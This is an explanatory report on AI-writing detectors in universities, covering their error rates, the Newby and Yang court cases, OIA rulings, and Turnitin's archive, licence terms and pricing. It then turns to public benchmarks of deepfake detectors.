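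ACU (2025) told staff that it would "pilot turning off" Turnitin's AI indicator from 17 March 2025. It kept Turnitin's plagiarism report. By then, ACU had known of problems with the detector for more than a year, according to its internal documents.

### What the accuracy tests found

The best-known evidence against detectors is a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford. According to Schnell, they ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI-generated wording. *Catching the wrong students*, by Aformeziem, reports that the same detectors were nearly perfect on essays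 by native speakers.

The study's results no longer describe current products, because vendors have replaced the models it tested. More recent tests of commercial detectors give very different results for human writing.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, reviews and résumés, and had four AI models write a counterpart to each passage. Epoch AI tested the detector versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established authors. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) used abstracts of academic papers, 306 of them from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have helped. The table gives the share of these human texts that each detector flagged. The two academic studies used a threshold of 0.5, and Epoch AI used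 the vendors' defaults.

| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, 1,992 passages | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI, 495 passages | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Karr and colleagues, 306 abstracts | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

The detectors with these low rates still caught AI text. In the Chicago study by Jabarian and Imas, Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages at the same threshold, depending on which model wrote them. In Epoch AI's test, Pangram caught all 297 passages that came from a simple prompt. Quoting the 61% figure as the error rate of current detectors is therefore wrong for at least these two products.

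None of the three tests, however, covered Turnitin, the detector involved in most of the disputes in this section, and none used student essays. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) provides the closest evidence on students' writing. It examined real university applications from before ChatGPT. GPTZero and Pangram had low false positive rates when only "AI" labels were counted. When the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted less confident verdicts, GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold. A university that treats every partial flag as suspicious will therefore accuse far more honest students than the lower rate would lead it to expect.

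Evidence on bias is also mixed. Schnell describes a study by Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, an admissions test, and found near-perfect accuracy and no disadvantage for non-native writers. But *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) cites a 2026 evaluation by Hadra and colleagues that found elevated false positive rates among learners of English as a foreign language. A detector that is fair on the standard exam it was trained for can still be unfair on a history essay.

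There is much less evidence about autistic writers. Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from general forums. The gap was statistically significant but small, and the researchers could only infer who was autistic from where they posted. Jabarian and Imas tested what appears to be a detector from the same family and found that it flagged 95% of human passages at the same nominal threshold. A difference that large reflects the test conditions more than the writers, and the result for autistic students may be quite different with a current product.

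### AI editing and deliberate evasion

Many students write a draft themselves and then ask a chatbot to improve it. Karr and colleagues imitated this by having Google's Gemini rewrite each abstract to improve its prose. Pangram flagged 64% of the rewritten abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively.

Karr and colleagues present these flags as a risk to students who use AI honestly. But their prompt asked for a rewrite with at least some changes, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. AI chose much of the wording, so a flag is arguably correct. However, a university's rules may depend on who had the ideas, which the score doesn't measure. ACU treats unauthorised paraphrasing or translation with AI as a breach in itself, while other universities may allow the same edit.

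In the same study, Pangram flagged 15% of unaltered abstracts from 2023 to 2025, including 27% of those in theology and 2% of those in chemistry. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors treat disciplines unevenly, but real AI use by recent authors seems a more likely explanation for much of the difference. Neither commercial detector flagged any of the 152 older abstracts in political science and theology. If theological prose by itself caused a 27% false positive rate, Pangram should have flagged some of the older theology abstracts too.

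Students who want to cheat can use a humaniser, software that rewrites AI text to evade detection. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written abstracts through a humaniser called Undetectable AI, Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96% of them. Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram still caught nearly all longer passages rewritten by a different humaniser, StealthGPT. A detector that catches text from one humaniser can evidently miss text from another. Imitating a particular writer's style also helps AI text evade detection. When Epoch AI gave chatbots five samples of an author's work and asked for a new piece in that style, the detectors missed 10% to 18% of the results, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones.

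A student who pastes in unedited chatbot prose stands a good chance of being caught, but one who first runs it through the right humaniser probably won't be. This weakens the argument that detectors deter cheating, and it means a low score doesn't prove that a student didn't use AI.

### The argument that some false accusations are unavoidable

Garland argues that no detector can avoid the problem if it looks only at a single submitted text. A university doesn't know how each student normally writes, and some students may write much like a chatbot.

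The proof uses total variation distance, which is the largest possible gap between the probabilities that two sources give to any set of texts. A distance of 0 means that the sources are identical, and 1 means that they never produce the same text. The essays that a detector would flag are one such set. If a student's writing is within a distance δ of AI output, the detector must flag at least (sensitivity − δ) of that student's honest essays. If a share π of students write that way, then across all students:

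false positive rate ≥ π × (sensitivity − δ)

In Garland's example, 10% of students are within a distance of 0.05, and the detector catches 80% of AI essays. The false positive rate is then at least 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.05), or 7.5%, which is 750 false flags per 10,000 honest essays. If a university capped the false positive rate at 1% for every student, it could catch at most 6% of AI essays.

The mathematics is sound, but the size of the problem depends entirely on π and δ, and Garland acknowledges that nobody has measured either. Garland cites the 61% error rate from 2023 as evidence that both are large. But that figure measures what seven old detectors couldn't distinguish, and a better detector may find differences they missed.

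The formula also gives an upper limit on π from a detector's measured accuracy. If a detector catches 99% of AI texts and flags fewer than 1% of honest ones, π is at most about 1.1% at the same δ of 0.05. Results like those in the table therefore suggest that very few of the writers tested produced text close to AI output. Most of them were published authors, and the work of first-year students answering the same narrow question may be closer. Garland expects more overlap on tasks such as a 500-word summary than on personal reflection.

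A useful detector will accuse some innocent writers as long as human and AI writing overlap at all, but a university can't work out from the theory alone whether to expect one false accusation a year or one a day. Garland recommends measuring the rate by running the detector on essays known to be written by humans, separately for each group of students and each type of task, before anyone uses it in a real case.

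### Melbourne's case for keeping the detector

The University of Melbourne has kept Turnitin's detector and explains why in its staff guidance, *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*. The university argues that much of the criticism concerns poor free tools, and that Turnitin trained its model on roughly two decades of student writing, with care to include second-language learners. It also disputes that a high score leads automatically to an allegation, because its rules require staff to find other evidence first, such as invented references or a sharp change from the student's earlier work.

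The university cites Turnitin's own tests from 2023, which counted a document as AI-written if its score exceeded 20%. The detector caught 84.2% of AI documents in a set of about 7,000. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of 800,000 papers that students submitted before 2019. The sample is large, but the vendor ran the test, and the detector may have changed in the three years since. An auditor would also want to know whether Turnitin trained the model on any of the same papers.

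If a detector wrongly flags 0.7% of honest essays and each error is independent, a student who submits 40 honest essays over a degree has about a 25% chance of being flagged at least once. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on a few students whose style resembles AI text, while most students are never flagged. The University of Melbourne warns staff that a formulaic style or discipline makes a false positive more likely.

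Its requirement for other evidence is the strongest part of its case, provided that the evidence is independent of the detector's score, as an invented reference is. A marker's feeling that the prose is too smooth is much closer to what the detector has already measured, so a student who writes plainly can fail both checks for the same reason.

In *The Algorithm on Trial*, a tutor told the student newspaper Farrago that markers are paid for 30 minutes per essay, while properly investigating one takes about two hours. The newspaper also interviewed a student whom the university accused four months after submission, based on a detector score above 50% and inconsistent referencing. The hearing lasted about five minutes, and the university dropped the allegation the following week. The student union's advocates say that training and policy changes in 2025 have improved matters, but they still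 don't consider the detector reliable enough to raise a concern by itself.

### What two courts decided

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in the university's programme for students with autism. Turnitin scored the essay as 100% AI-generated. His professor gave it zero and reported him, and the university ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby denied using AI and sent in results from two other detectors that classed the essay as human-written. Adelphi rejected his appeal, and he sued.

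In January 2026 the judge, Randy Sue Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. She found several faults:

- The professor had emailed Newby to say that he had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and encouraged him to contest the finding. Marber held that this undermined the original accusation.
- Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, which its own student code guaranteed.
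- The integrity officer had not considered the two other detector results.
- The same officer had issued the decision and ruled on the appeal.

Marber did not decide whether Newby had used AI, whether Turnitin's detector is reliable, or whether a university could rely on it after a fair hearing. New York courts review private universities' discipline narrowly, asking whether the university acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* reported that the judge found the allegations "completely false", but the ruling contains no such finding. Newsday had earlier attributed those words to Newby.

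His victory also rests partly on weak evidence, because two other detectors can't prove that a person wrote an essay any more than Turnitin's score can prove that AI did. Marber's point was only that a university that accepts a detector's result as evidence has to consider the results that contradict it.

The University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, a doctoral student, after a committee of academics reviewed his answers to an eight-hour exam and said they showed signs of AI. He took the exam in August 2024, and its instructions banned AI tools, according to LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025). *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026) reports that the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion in February 2026 because substantial evidence supported it. GPTZero had also flagged the exam, according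 to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), a list kept by a company that sells help with application essays.

Both courts examined how the university reached its decision, so a student who had used AI could win on Newby's grounds and an honest one could lose on Yang's. GradPilot knew of no US court that had ruled on whether detectors are valid evidence, although a federal regulator has acted against one vendor's accuracy claims. Few students can afford to go to court. Newby's case cost a six-figure sum, and the penalty at issue was one zero and a workshop.

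### The ombudsman's rulings in England and Wales

Students in England and Wales have a cheaper route. Once they have exhausted their university's appeals, they can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for higher education. Its *AI and academic misconduct* (July 2025) summarises six cases, five of them about students accused of using AI.

Secrecy was a recurring problem. One university called an international student to an oral examination after Turnitin flagged some coursework. The university shared none of its evidence beforehand and never asked how the student had done the work. The student had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, believing the rules allowed it for second-language writers. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) upheld the student's complaint.

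The OIA also upheld a complaint from an autistic student who had received a mark of zero. The detector had flagged an earlier essay by the student, but the university had accepted that AI didn't write it. The panel had looked beyond the software and compared the new essay with other work, but it hadn't shown the student all of that work or properly considered the student's planning notes. When the university reconsidered, it found no misconduct, according to the OIA.

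Another student told a viva panel that they had used Google to find synonyms. The university treated this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase. The OIA found no such admission in the transcript, and criticised the university for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. It upheld the complaint only in part, because a separate finding of collusion was reasonable. In another case, involving false references, the university agreed to reconsider after the OIA questioned whether it had engaged with the student's drafts and explanation.

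The ombudsman, the OIA, rejected a complaint from a student who had admitted in a viva to using AI in a dissertation without declaring it. The university had clear rules, considered the student's notes and gave a fair hearing. The OIA also rejected a complaint from an MBA student who had run a marker's feedback through a detector and concluded that AI had written part of it. The OIA thought it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account, since detectors "can be unreliable". A university that relies on that reasoning to defend its staff should also apply it to students accused of using AI.

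These few selected cases show what independent reviewers found had gone wrong, but not how often universities make such mistakes. The OIA says it receives few complaints about AI.

### Answering a score that nobody can test

The OIA's *Casework note* places the burden of proving misconduct on the university, not the student. The usual standard of proof is the balance of probability, meaning that misconduct is more likely than not. A detector score alone can appear to meet that standard.

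The table uses Turnitin's sensitivity of 84.2% and shows how often a flag is correct at two base rates. The 5% row uses a hypothetical rate for students whose writing the detector handles badly.

| False positive rate | 10% of essays AI-written | 1% of essays AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7%, Turnitin's figure | 93% | 55% |
| 5%, hypothetical group | 65% | 15% |

On Turnitin's own figures, a flag is more likely right than wrong even when only one essay in 100 is AI-written. But the same flag would usually be wrong for a student in the hypothetical group, and neither the panel nor the student knows which row applies. If the panel treats the score as enough evidence, it decides the case against the student using an average error rate that may not apply to them.

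To challenge a detector's result, a student would need to know how the detector performs on similar writing. Ordinary plagiarism software identifies the source that the student supposedly copied, so the student can check it. Chambers and Kelley point out that there is no such source with AI detectors. At the University of Melbourne, students can't even see the percentage or the highlighted passages in Turnitin's system, which the university attributes to "system constraints". Staff could still give an accused student a copy of the report, and the OIA expects universities in England and Wales to do so before any meeting.

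Even a student who sees the detector's report may have no reasoning to rebut, because the report can highlight most of an essay without explaining why. The student then has to show how they wrote the essay. Drafts and a document's editing history can do this well. A student at the University of California, Davis, cleared his name with his Google Docs history in 2023, according to GradPilot. But someone who writes in one sitting or deletes old drafts has less evidence to show, despite being no more likely to be guilty. A viva held months later partly tests memory, so the OIA tells universities to allow for the delay.

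A fairer procedure would make the university do some of this work, since it makes the accusation and has to answer for it, even though the vendor supplies the score. The university could run the detector on essays that the same student wrote under supervision, with the student's agreement. If the detector flags those too, the original flag is very weak evidence. The university could also disclose the detector's version, threshold, and error rate on known human essays from the same course. Few universities could produce that error rate today, because they would have to carry out for themselves the audit by student group that Garland proposes.

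### Doing without a score

Other universities have switched their detectors off. Aformeziem reports that the University of Waterloo in Canada did so in September 2025 and Curtin University in Australia in January 2026. Aformeziem wants UK universities to stop using detectors as primary evidence until someone independent has validated them.

Switching off the detector doesn't stop false accusations, because markers can still suspect students of using AI. GradPilot describes a pending lawsuit against the University of Michigan that involves no commercial detector. The student alleges that an instructor gave her outline to a chatbot and treated the resemblance between its answer and her essay as proof that she had used AI. The studies described earlier found that people's unaided accuracy at spotting AI-generated media is often close to chance, so a university that drops a good detector could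 end up with worse evidence.

The more lasting remedy is to change how students are assessed. Melbourne is moving towards oral exams and supervised tasks. The University of Sydney has a "two-lane" system, which allows AI in some assessments and so removes the need to detect it there. These changes cost more than take-home essays. A ten-minute conversation with each of 300 students takes 50 hours of staff time, excluding marking.

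## What Turnitin keeps and what it costs to leave

A university that switches off Turnitin's AI detector may still send the company every essay its students write. Turnitin's older product checks for copied text by comparing each new paper with web pages, journals and other students' papers. The comparison depends on a huge archive of student work, which is one reason universities find it hard to leave Turnitin.

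### How the archive works

*A.V. v. iParadigms, LLC* (Traxler, 2009), a US appeal court's ruling on a copyright claim by four school pupils, describes how Turnitin works. The software turns a paper into a digital fingerprint, looks for matches and reports what percentage of it appears unoriginal. If the school has chosen the archiving option, Turnitin also stores the paper and compares later papers with it.

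By June 2025 Turnitin's archive held 1.9 billion student papers, according to Undark's *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* (2025), a republished investigation by the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup. Each added paper makes the product more useful to all its customers. If a student copies an essay from a friend at another university, text matching can catch it only if the friend's essay is in the same archive. If all universities were the same size, an archive covering 90% of them could catch up to 90% of such copying, while a new rival covering 5% could catch at most 5%, however good its software. Carrillo (2026), in *Turnitin user agreement changes postponed after Higher Education sector backlash*, cites an estimate that 98% of UK universities use Turnitin.

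### What the licence allows

Students outside the European Union who submit a paper give Turnitin a "perpetual, worldwide, irrevocable license" to use it to provide and improve its services, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026). The terms for students in the EU are narrower and tie the processing of their data to a public task, such as checking academic integrity. That wording puts British students under the broader licence, although UK data protection law still covers their personal data.

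The University of Ottawa's *5A* (2025), a data-use clause in its own contract with Turnitin, lets Turnitin use submissions to develop new products, including AI products, if the use doesn't identify anyone. It then says that these uses relate to "purely statistical data", such as word counts. But it also allows Turnitin to train its AI detector on submissions if the university has switched the detector on and doesn't keep its papers in a private archive. Training a detector takes more than word counts, so these provisions are hard to reconcile. Under these terms, though, a university that switches off the detector clearly also stops Turnitin from training it on that university's essays.

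In July 2026 Turnitin was about to introduce a new user licence that would have let it use student work for "improving or developing AI tools". Dickinson (2026) reports in *A supplier shouldn’t be able to rewrite who owns students’ essays* that the company paused the change the day before it was due, after universities' representative bodies objected. Turnitin has since postponed the licence until at least September 2027 and agreed to redraft it with UCISA, a membership body for university technology staff.

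Turnitin says it trains no generative model, but a spokesperson told Luckhurst (2026), in *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount*, that it does train a classifier to identify likely AI writing. Dickinson, who works for the students' union at York, points out that the company's denial covers generative AI, while the proposed terms covered AI tools in general. He also argues that students can't meaningfully consent when they have to use Turnitin to pass their courses. However, a detector trained on real student essays will probably wrongly flag fewer honest students than one trained on text from the web.

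### Who can delete a paper

Students can't delete their own work. An instructor must request deletion and the university's Turnitin administrator must approve it, according to Imperial College London's *Delete a paper*. The administrator can recover the paper for 30 days, after which nobody can. Imperial also tells staff that instructors must request each deletion separately and that removing a paper from the inbox only hides it.

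A university can also limit the grounds for removing a paper from the archive. Queen Mary University of London's *Protecting Student Information* allows requests about the wrong file or commercially sensitive content, but rejects those about intellectual property because the stored copy doesn't change who owns the work. That's correct, but students who object to the archive usually care about what Turnitin does with the copy.

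Administrators can avoid some of these problems by choosing a private repository at the start. Turnitin's *Data Privacy* explains that only users in the same account can search it. This keeps a university's papers out of the global archive, but other universities then can't find essays copied from those papers.

### What the court decided about archiving

The pupils in *A.V. v. iParadigms* sued Turnitin's parent company for storing their essays without permission. Their schools, in Virginia and Arizona, had chosen the archiving option. According to the complaint, the schools gave a zero to anyone who didn't submit through Turnitin. Three of the pupils had written on their papers that they objected to archiving.

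In 2009 the appeal court ruled for Turnitin. It held that archiving the essays was fair use, an exception in US copyright law, because the company used them to detect copying, which was entirely different from the pupils' purpose in writing them. The court also held that storing a whole essay unaltered could be fair, and that the company's profits didn't outweigh the other considerations.

The trial court had also held that the pupils were bound by the agreement they accepted by clicking "I Agree". It found no evidence that the company, rather than their schools, had coerced them. The appeal court did not decide whether the agreement was binding, according to Proskauer's *Are Clickwrap Agreements with Minors Enforceable* (2009).

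The ruling is good precedent in the United States for keeping papers to compare with later ones. The court didn't consider training an AI model on them, and its decision doesn't bind British courts. The ruling also suggests that a student who objects may do better to challenge the institution. Undark reports that in 2003 a student at McGill University in Canada failed several assignments after refusing to use Turnitin, then won the right to have his papers graded without it.

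### What universities pay

CalMatters and The Markup found that 57 Californian institutions had spent more than $15 million on Turnitin. Most supplied only three to seven years of records, and the state has 149 public colleges and universities, so the real total is much higher. College of the Canyons, a community college, paid less than $6,500 for its first campus-wide licence in 2005 and almost $47,000 in 2025.

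Prices per student vary widely. For the same product in 2021–22, the City University of New York paid $1.79, the University of California, Berkeley $2.11, and a continuing education division at UC Irvine $6.50, according to The Markup's *Turnitin charged colleges vastly different amounts to detect plagarism* (2025). A retired Cal State purchasing official told The Markup that a customer's size and reputation affect the price. In Britain, the government's procurement site, Find a Tender (2025), lists a two-year contract with Sheffield Hallam University for £149,419 including VAT.

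Turnitin switched on AI detection for all customers in 2023 at no extra charge, then made it a paid add-on from June 2024, according to *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability* (Alvarado, 2024), a notice to staff at San Francisco State University.

Turnitin's 2025 price for the California State University system, which includes San Francisco State, was $2.71 per student for text matching alone and $3.19 with AI detection. Only six campuses bought AI detection at first. Turnitin then offered a price of $3.12 if the central office bought it for the whole system, and 16 more campuses got it. The detector added $163,000 to the system's 2025 bill of more than $1.1 million, so dropping it would save about 15%.

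### Switching off the detector or leaving the company

The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) cites the detector's unreliability, its bias against students whose first language isn't English, and the expense to a Canadian university of paying in US dollars. In Waterloo's own tests, the detector more than once scored human writing as 100% AI-generated. Waterloo withdrew only the AI function, which implies that it kept Turnitin for text matching. Curtin's decision also concerned the detector. These universities dropped a feature, which is much easier than dropping the vendor.

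Waterloo and Curtin switched off Turnitin's AI detector but kept all the benefits of its archive, because text matching works without the detector. A university that leaves Turnitin can no longer search the archive. Thomas Lancaster of Imperial College London suggested to Times Higher Education that a group of universities could build a shared detection tool.

Several British universities are moving to SafeAssign, a text-matching tool with its own global database of student papers that is built into the course software Blackboard. But a change of supplier doesn't always last. Californian community colleges had negotiated prices with VeriCite, a rival that claimed no rights over students' work and let colleges opt out of pooling it. Turnitin bought VeriCite in 2018 and brought in its own terms.

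The archive may become less of an advantage to Turnitin if cheating students generate essays instead of copying them. The University of Westminster, which is leaving Turnitin, argues that text matching is largely ineffective against AI-written essays because they match no earlier source. Staff at College of the Canyons say they almost never see traditional plagiarism in the reports any more.

**Integration with course software.** Once a college connects Turnitin to its course software, Turnitin scans every assignment by default. A photography professor at College of the Canyons had largely stopped using Turnitin, but she started checking its reports again when they appeared in the system where she read students' work. Waterloo and Curtin could leave such connections in place.

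The University of Westminster's contract with Turnitin ends on 31 July 2027, and Turnitin can't hand over the feedback that markers have entered on students' work. Westminster says its regulator requires it to keep coursework for up to nine years, so staff will download submissions from the current semester and the previous eight academic years. To leave time for this, the university will stop accepting new Turnitin submissions after the first semester, months before the contract ends. Staff also have to move their marking schemes to Blackboard and preserve the records of any open misconduct cases.

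Westminster was better placed than most to leave, because Blackboard already handled about a third of its submissions and the university didn't use Turnitin's AI detector. Southampton is also leaving, and the change there also affects Gradescope, a marking tool, because Turnitin owns it and the same licence terms apply, according to the university's *Leaving Turnitin*.

**Bundled pricing.** Waterloo could save the cost of the AI feature and keep the rest of Turnitin. A single Cal State campus would probably save little by switching the feature off, since the discount depends on a purchase for the whole system. Long contracts also delay a decision to leave. Berkeley's runs for ten years and costs nearly $1.2 million. Southampton has told departments to stop using Turnitin while its contract runs out, which Dickinson says avoids the cost of ending it early.

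Staff routines are the one source of lock-in that also affects a university that only drops the detector. When Washington State University cancelled AI detection in February 2026, staff objected that the change came mid-semester and without warning, according to the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. Leaving Turnitin altogether disrupts far more people. Southampton's guidance includes help for staff who know how to set assignments only in Turnitin, and Westminster is running workshops and drop-in clinics. Cal Poly San Luis Obispo cancelled its whole contract in 2024 because too few staff used the product to justify the price.

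Newcastle is leaving too. Times Higher Education's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reports that UCL will phase out Turnitin's Feedback Studio for submission and marking, and that UCL attributes this to the proposed licence. Times Higher Education's *Turnitin chief* (2026) reports that Turnitin's chief executive, Chris Caren, accepts that the company communicated the changes badly, but says some universities short of money are using the changes as an excuse to leave. He may be partly right, since Westminster's stated reasons don't include data use. These exits show that a university can leave if it has most of a year to prepare.

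### Testing a detector that changes

A university that stays with Turnitin needs to know how often the detector is wrong, but an outsider can't easily find out. When the pupils sued, only users enrolled in an active class could submit a paper. One pupil got in with a password meant for a college course, and the company brought counterclaims against him under federal and Virginia computer crime laws. The trial court rejected the counterclaims, but the appeal court revived them. A researcher who tests the service without a customer's permission could face similar claims.

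Customers can test Turnitin's detector themselves, as Waterloo did, but the results go out of date when Turnitin updates it. Turnitin released an update on 14 October 2025, and the University of Bristol told its staff on 20 November (*Turnitin AI writing reports update*, 2025). The new model applied automatically to all new submissions, with no visible change to the report. Turnitin had also changed the detector that August to catch text from humanisers.

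Suppose a university had tested the detector that summer on 3,000 essays known to be human-written, and found that it wrongly flagged 21 of them, or 0.7%. By mid-October, Turnitin was using a different model to score new work. The new model's false-flag rate might have been higher or lower, and the university would have had to repeat the test to find out. Waterloo's discouraging results have the same limitation, because they came before the October update.

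Updates also make old scores hard to check. Turnitin doesn't redo earlier reports, and Bristol warned that a draft and a final version might score differently if an update came between them. A student who challenges a September score in December, after an update, can't reproduce it by resubmitting the essay, because the new model will score it. If the second score is lower, the first may have been a mistake, or the new model may be missing AI text that the old one caught. Cases can last six months, as one did at Australian Catholic University, so an update is likely to happen during some of them.

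The same problem affects claims about cheating in general. Turnitin reported that about 15% of essays submitted since October 2025 contained more than 80% AI writing, a marked increase on its original detector's results (Lagonsin, 2026, *Turnitin flags AI surge as students seek feedback, not fakes*). Students may well be using more AI, but a newer model may also be detecting more of it. Turnitin could separate the two effects by running the current model on archived essays from 2023.

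The archive would also be well suited to an audit. Turnitin could repeat its 2023 test on older student papers with each new model, and publish false positive rates by subject and type of assignment. Customers can do part of such an audit with their own records. Since November 2025 they have been able to export AI scores as a spreadsheet, according to the National College of Ireland's *Turnitin Guide*. These scores would show how many essays the detector flags, but not how many of those flags are wrong.

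### The case for secrecy and retention

Turnitin has good reasons for some of these practices. Unlimited access to the detector would help makers of humanisers evade it. The company also has to update its model as chatbots and humanisers change, and a version frozen for a year to suit auditors would miss more cheating.

Long retention helps catch students who hand in essays from several years ago, and makes the evidence harder to remove. According to Imperial's guidance, one-at-a-time deletion is meant to prevent misuse and mistakes. Turnitin told Times Higher Education that it limits the use of personal data and applies techniques such as anonymisation.

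These arguments support keeping the model's inner workings secret and being careful about deletion. They don't justify hiding which version produced a score, since a date or version number would be of little use to a cheat. The need to compare essays also doesn't explain why the licence has to be perpetual. VeriCite claimed no rights over the papers it compared across the campuses in its contract.

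### Contract terms that would help

A university could ask for these terms when it renews:

- **Test access.** The university, or a tester it appoints, may run essays of known origin through the detector, keep them out of the archive and publish the results.
- **Notice of updates.** Every report carries a version number. The vendor announces changes in advance, supplies error rates for the new model and keeps the old one available until open misconduct cases are finished.
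- **Deletion.** The university can delete papers in bulk, including when the contract ends, and the vendor can't put them to new uses without its agreement.
- **Export.** The university can download submissions, feedback and reports in a usable format, both during the contract and for some months afterwards.

Turnitin has promised Queen's University in Canada at least 30 days' notice of any change to the licence terms, according to Reilly (2026) in *Turnitin proposal to train AI on student work draws criticism*. That is far too little for a university that needs most of a year to stop using Turnitin.

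A single customer may struggle to get such terms. A standard Turnitin agreement with schools (Turnitin, 2025) requires customers to accept its terms "without modification", though both sides can agree changes in writing. UCISA has a better chance, because it is negotiating while several universities are leaving. Sivarajah and Dickinson (2026), in *Turnitin’s licence pause gives SUs a year to ask questions*, urge students' unions to use the delay to press for a review of the product's cost, the evidence for it and who owns students' work.

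## Public tests of deepfake detectors in the UK and the US

Turnitin's customers know little about its detector's error rates beyond what the company publishes. Institutions can learn more about detectors of fake images, videos or voices, because researchers have published comparisons of them and the British and American governments have started programmes to test them.

The Electoral Commission, which regulates elections in the UK, could use the results of such tests. Ball (2026) reports in *UK Election Watchdog Develops AI System to Flag Deepfakes Within 3 Hours* that the commission is developing an AI system to tell candidates about significant deepfakes within three hours of their appearing on social media. Its chief executive, Vijay Rangarajan, cited a fake video from Ireland's 2025 presidential election in which Catherine Connolly, who went on to win, appeared to withdraw. A candidate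 may learn of a video like that too late if the British system misses it, and would have an excuse to disown something they really said if the system flagged a genuine recording.

### How a detector learns

Developers train image, video and audio detectors on labelled genuine and AI-made files, much as they train text detectors. The model gives each file a score *p* between 0 and 1, where 1 means fake. A loss function then turns each error into a number:

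loss = −ln(p) for a fake file, or −ln(1 − p) for a genuine one

A fake that scores 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and a fake that scores 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. Training software adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss, then repeats this over many thousands of files. Nobody specifies which features to use, so the model learns whatever separates the fake files from the real ones.

The signs a deepfake detector looks for usually include traces of the generator, such as faint checkerboard patterns in an image. Some fakes carry traces in only a small area. Lip-sync software repaints the mouth and jaw in a real video, and inpainting uses AI to fill in a selected part of a real photo. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (Roca, Postiglione and colleagues, 2025) describes inpainted images as generally harder to detect.

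Traces also differ from one generator to another. In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) tested DecopyAI, a free detector, on ten faces from each of several generators. The detector caught all ten from StyleGAN3 but only one of the ten from StarGAN2, a generator of the same general type.

Compression and low resolution also weaken detectors. JPEG and video compression save space by discarding fine detail that people barely notice, including many of the traces that detectors look for. Shrinking a picture averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs the traces further. Social media platforms often compress and shrink everything that people upload. According to Roca and colleagues, some forgers also lower the resolution on purpose, add noise to a recording or insert AI-generated frames into real footage. *Continuously Evolving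 Deepfake Detection* cites a benchmark from the company Sumsub in which simple changes in quality defeated most open-source detectors.

Developers can add compressed copies and new generators to the training files. This helps until someone releases another generator.

### Where the 45–50% figure comes from

Detectors lose 45% to 50% of their performance outside the laboratory, according to a widely quoted figure from *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, by Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025). They collected suspicious files from users of TrueMedia.org, a free detection service used by journalists and fact-checkers, and from social media posts flagged by other people. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the files by tracing original sources and looking for signs of AI, and left out any file they couldn't classify.

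The researchers ran nine main open-source detectors, three for each medium, and compared each one's AUC with its AUC on the test files its developers had used. The table averages their published results.

| Medium | AUC on the original test files | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 48% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 45% |

The paper's headline figure for video is a 50% fall in AUC, but its detailed results give 41%. These percentages understate how much skill the detectors lost, because an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing and only the part above 0.5 reflects skill. By that measure, the detectors lost about 90% of their skill on video and images and 97% on audio.

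The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) overstates the evidence when it says on the web page for its *GenAI* deepfake project that "current" detection systems degrade by 45–50% in operational deployment. The percentages describe nine free models available in 2024 and don't cover any commercial product.

Chandra and colleagues tested 22 commercial models separately, from companies including Hive, Reality Defender and Pindrop. None of the vendors saw the files in advance. The best accuracy was 78% for video, 89% for audio and 82% for images. The audio figure is probably too high, because when labellers couldn't trace a suspicious recording, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it. Buyers couldn't use these scores to choose a product, because the researchers' contracts required them to hide which company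 earned which score.

The researchers estimate that human analysts would be at least 90% accurate, because the labellers rarely disagreed with their team leader. But the labellers could search the web for the original of a doctored speech, while the detectors had only the file.

Some weaknesses came from gaps in the training data. Two open-source video detectors were about 21% less accurate on clips that seemed to come from diffusion models, the type of generator behind OpenAI's Sora. Retraining them on part of the collection shrank the gap to about 5%. Background music, which forgers often add, was a harder problem. Even after retraining, audio detectors were about 18% less accurate on clips with music.

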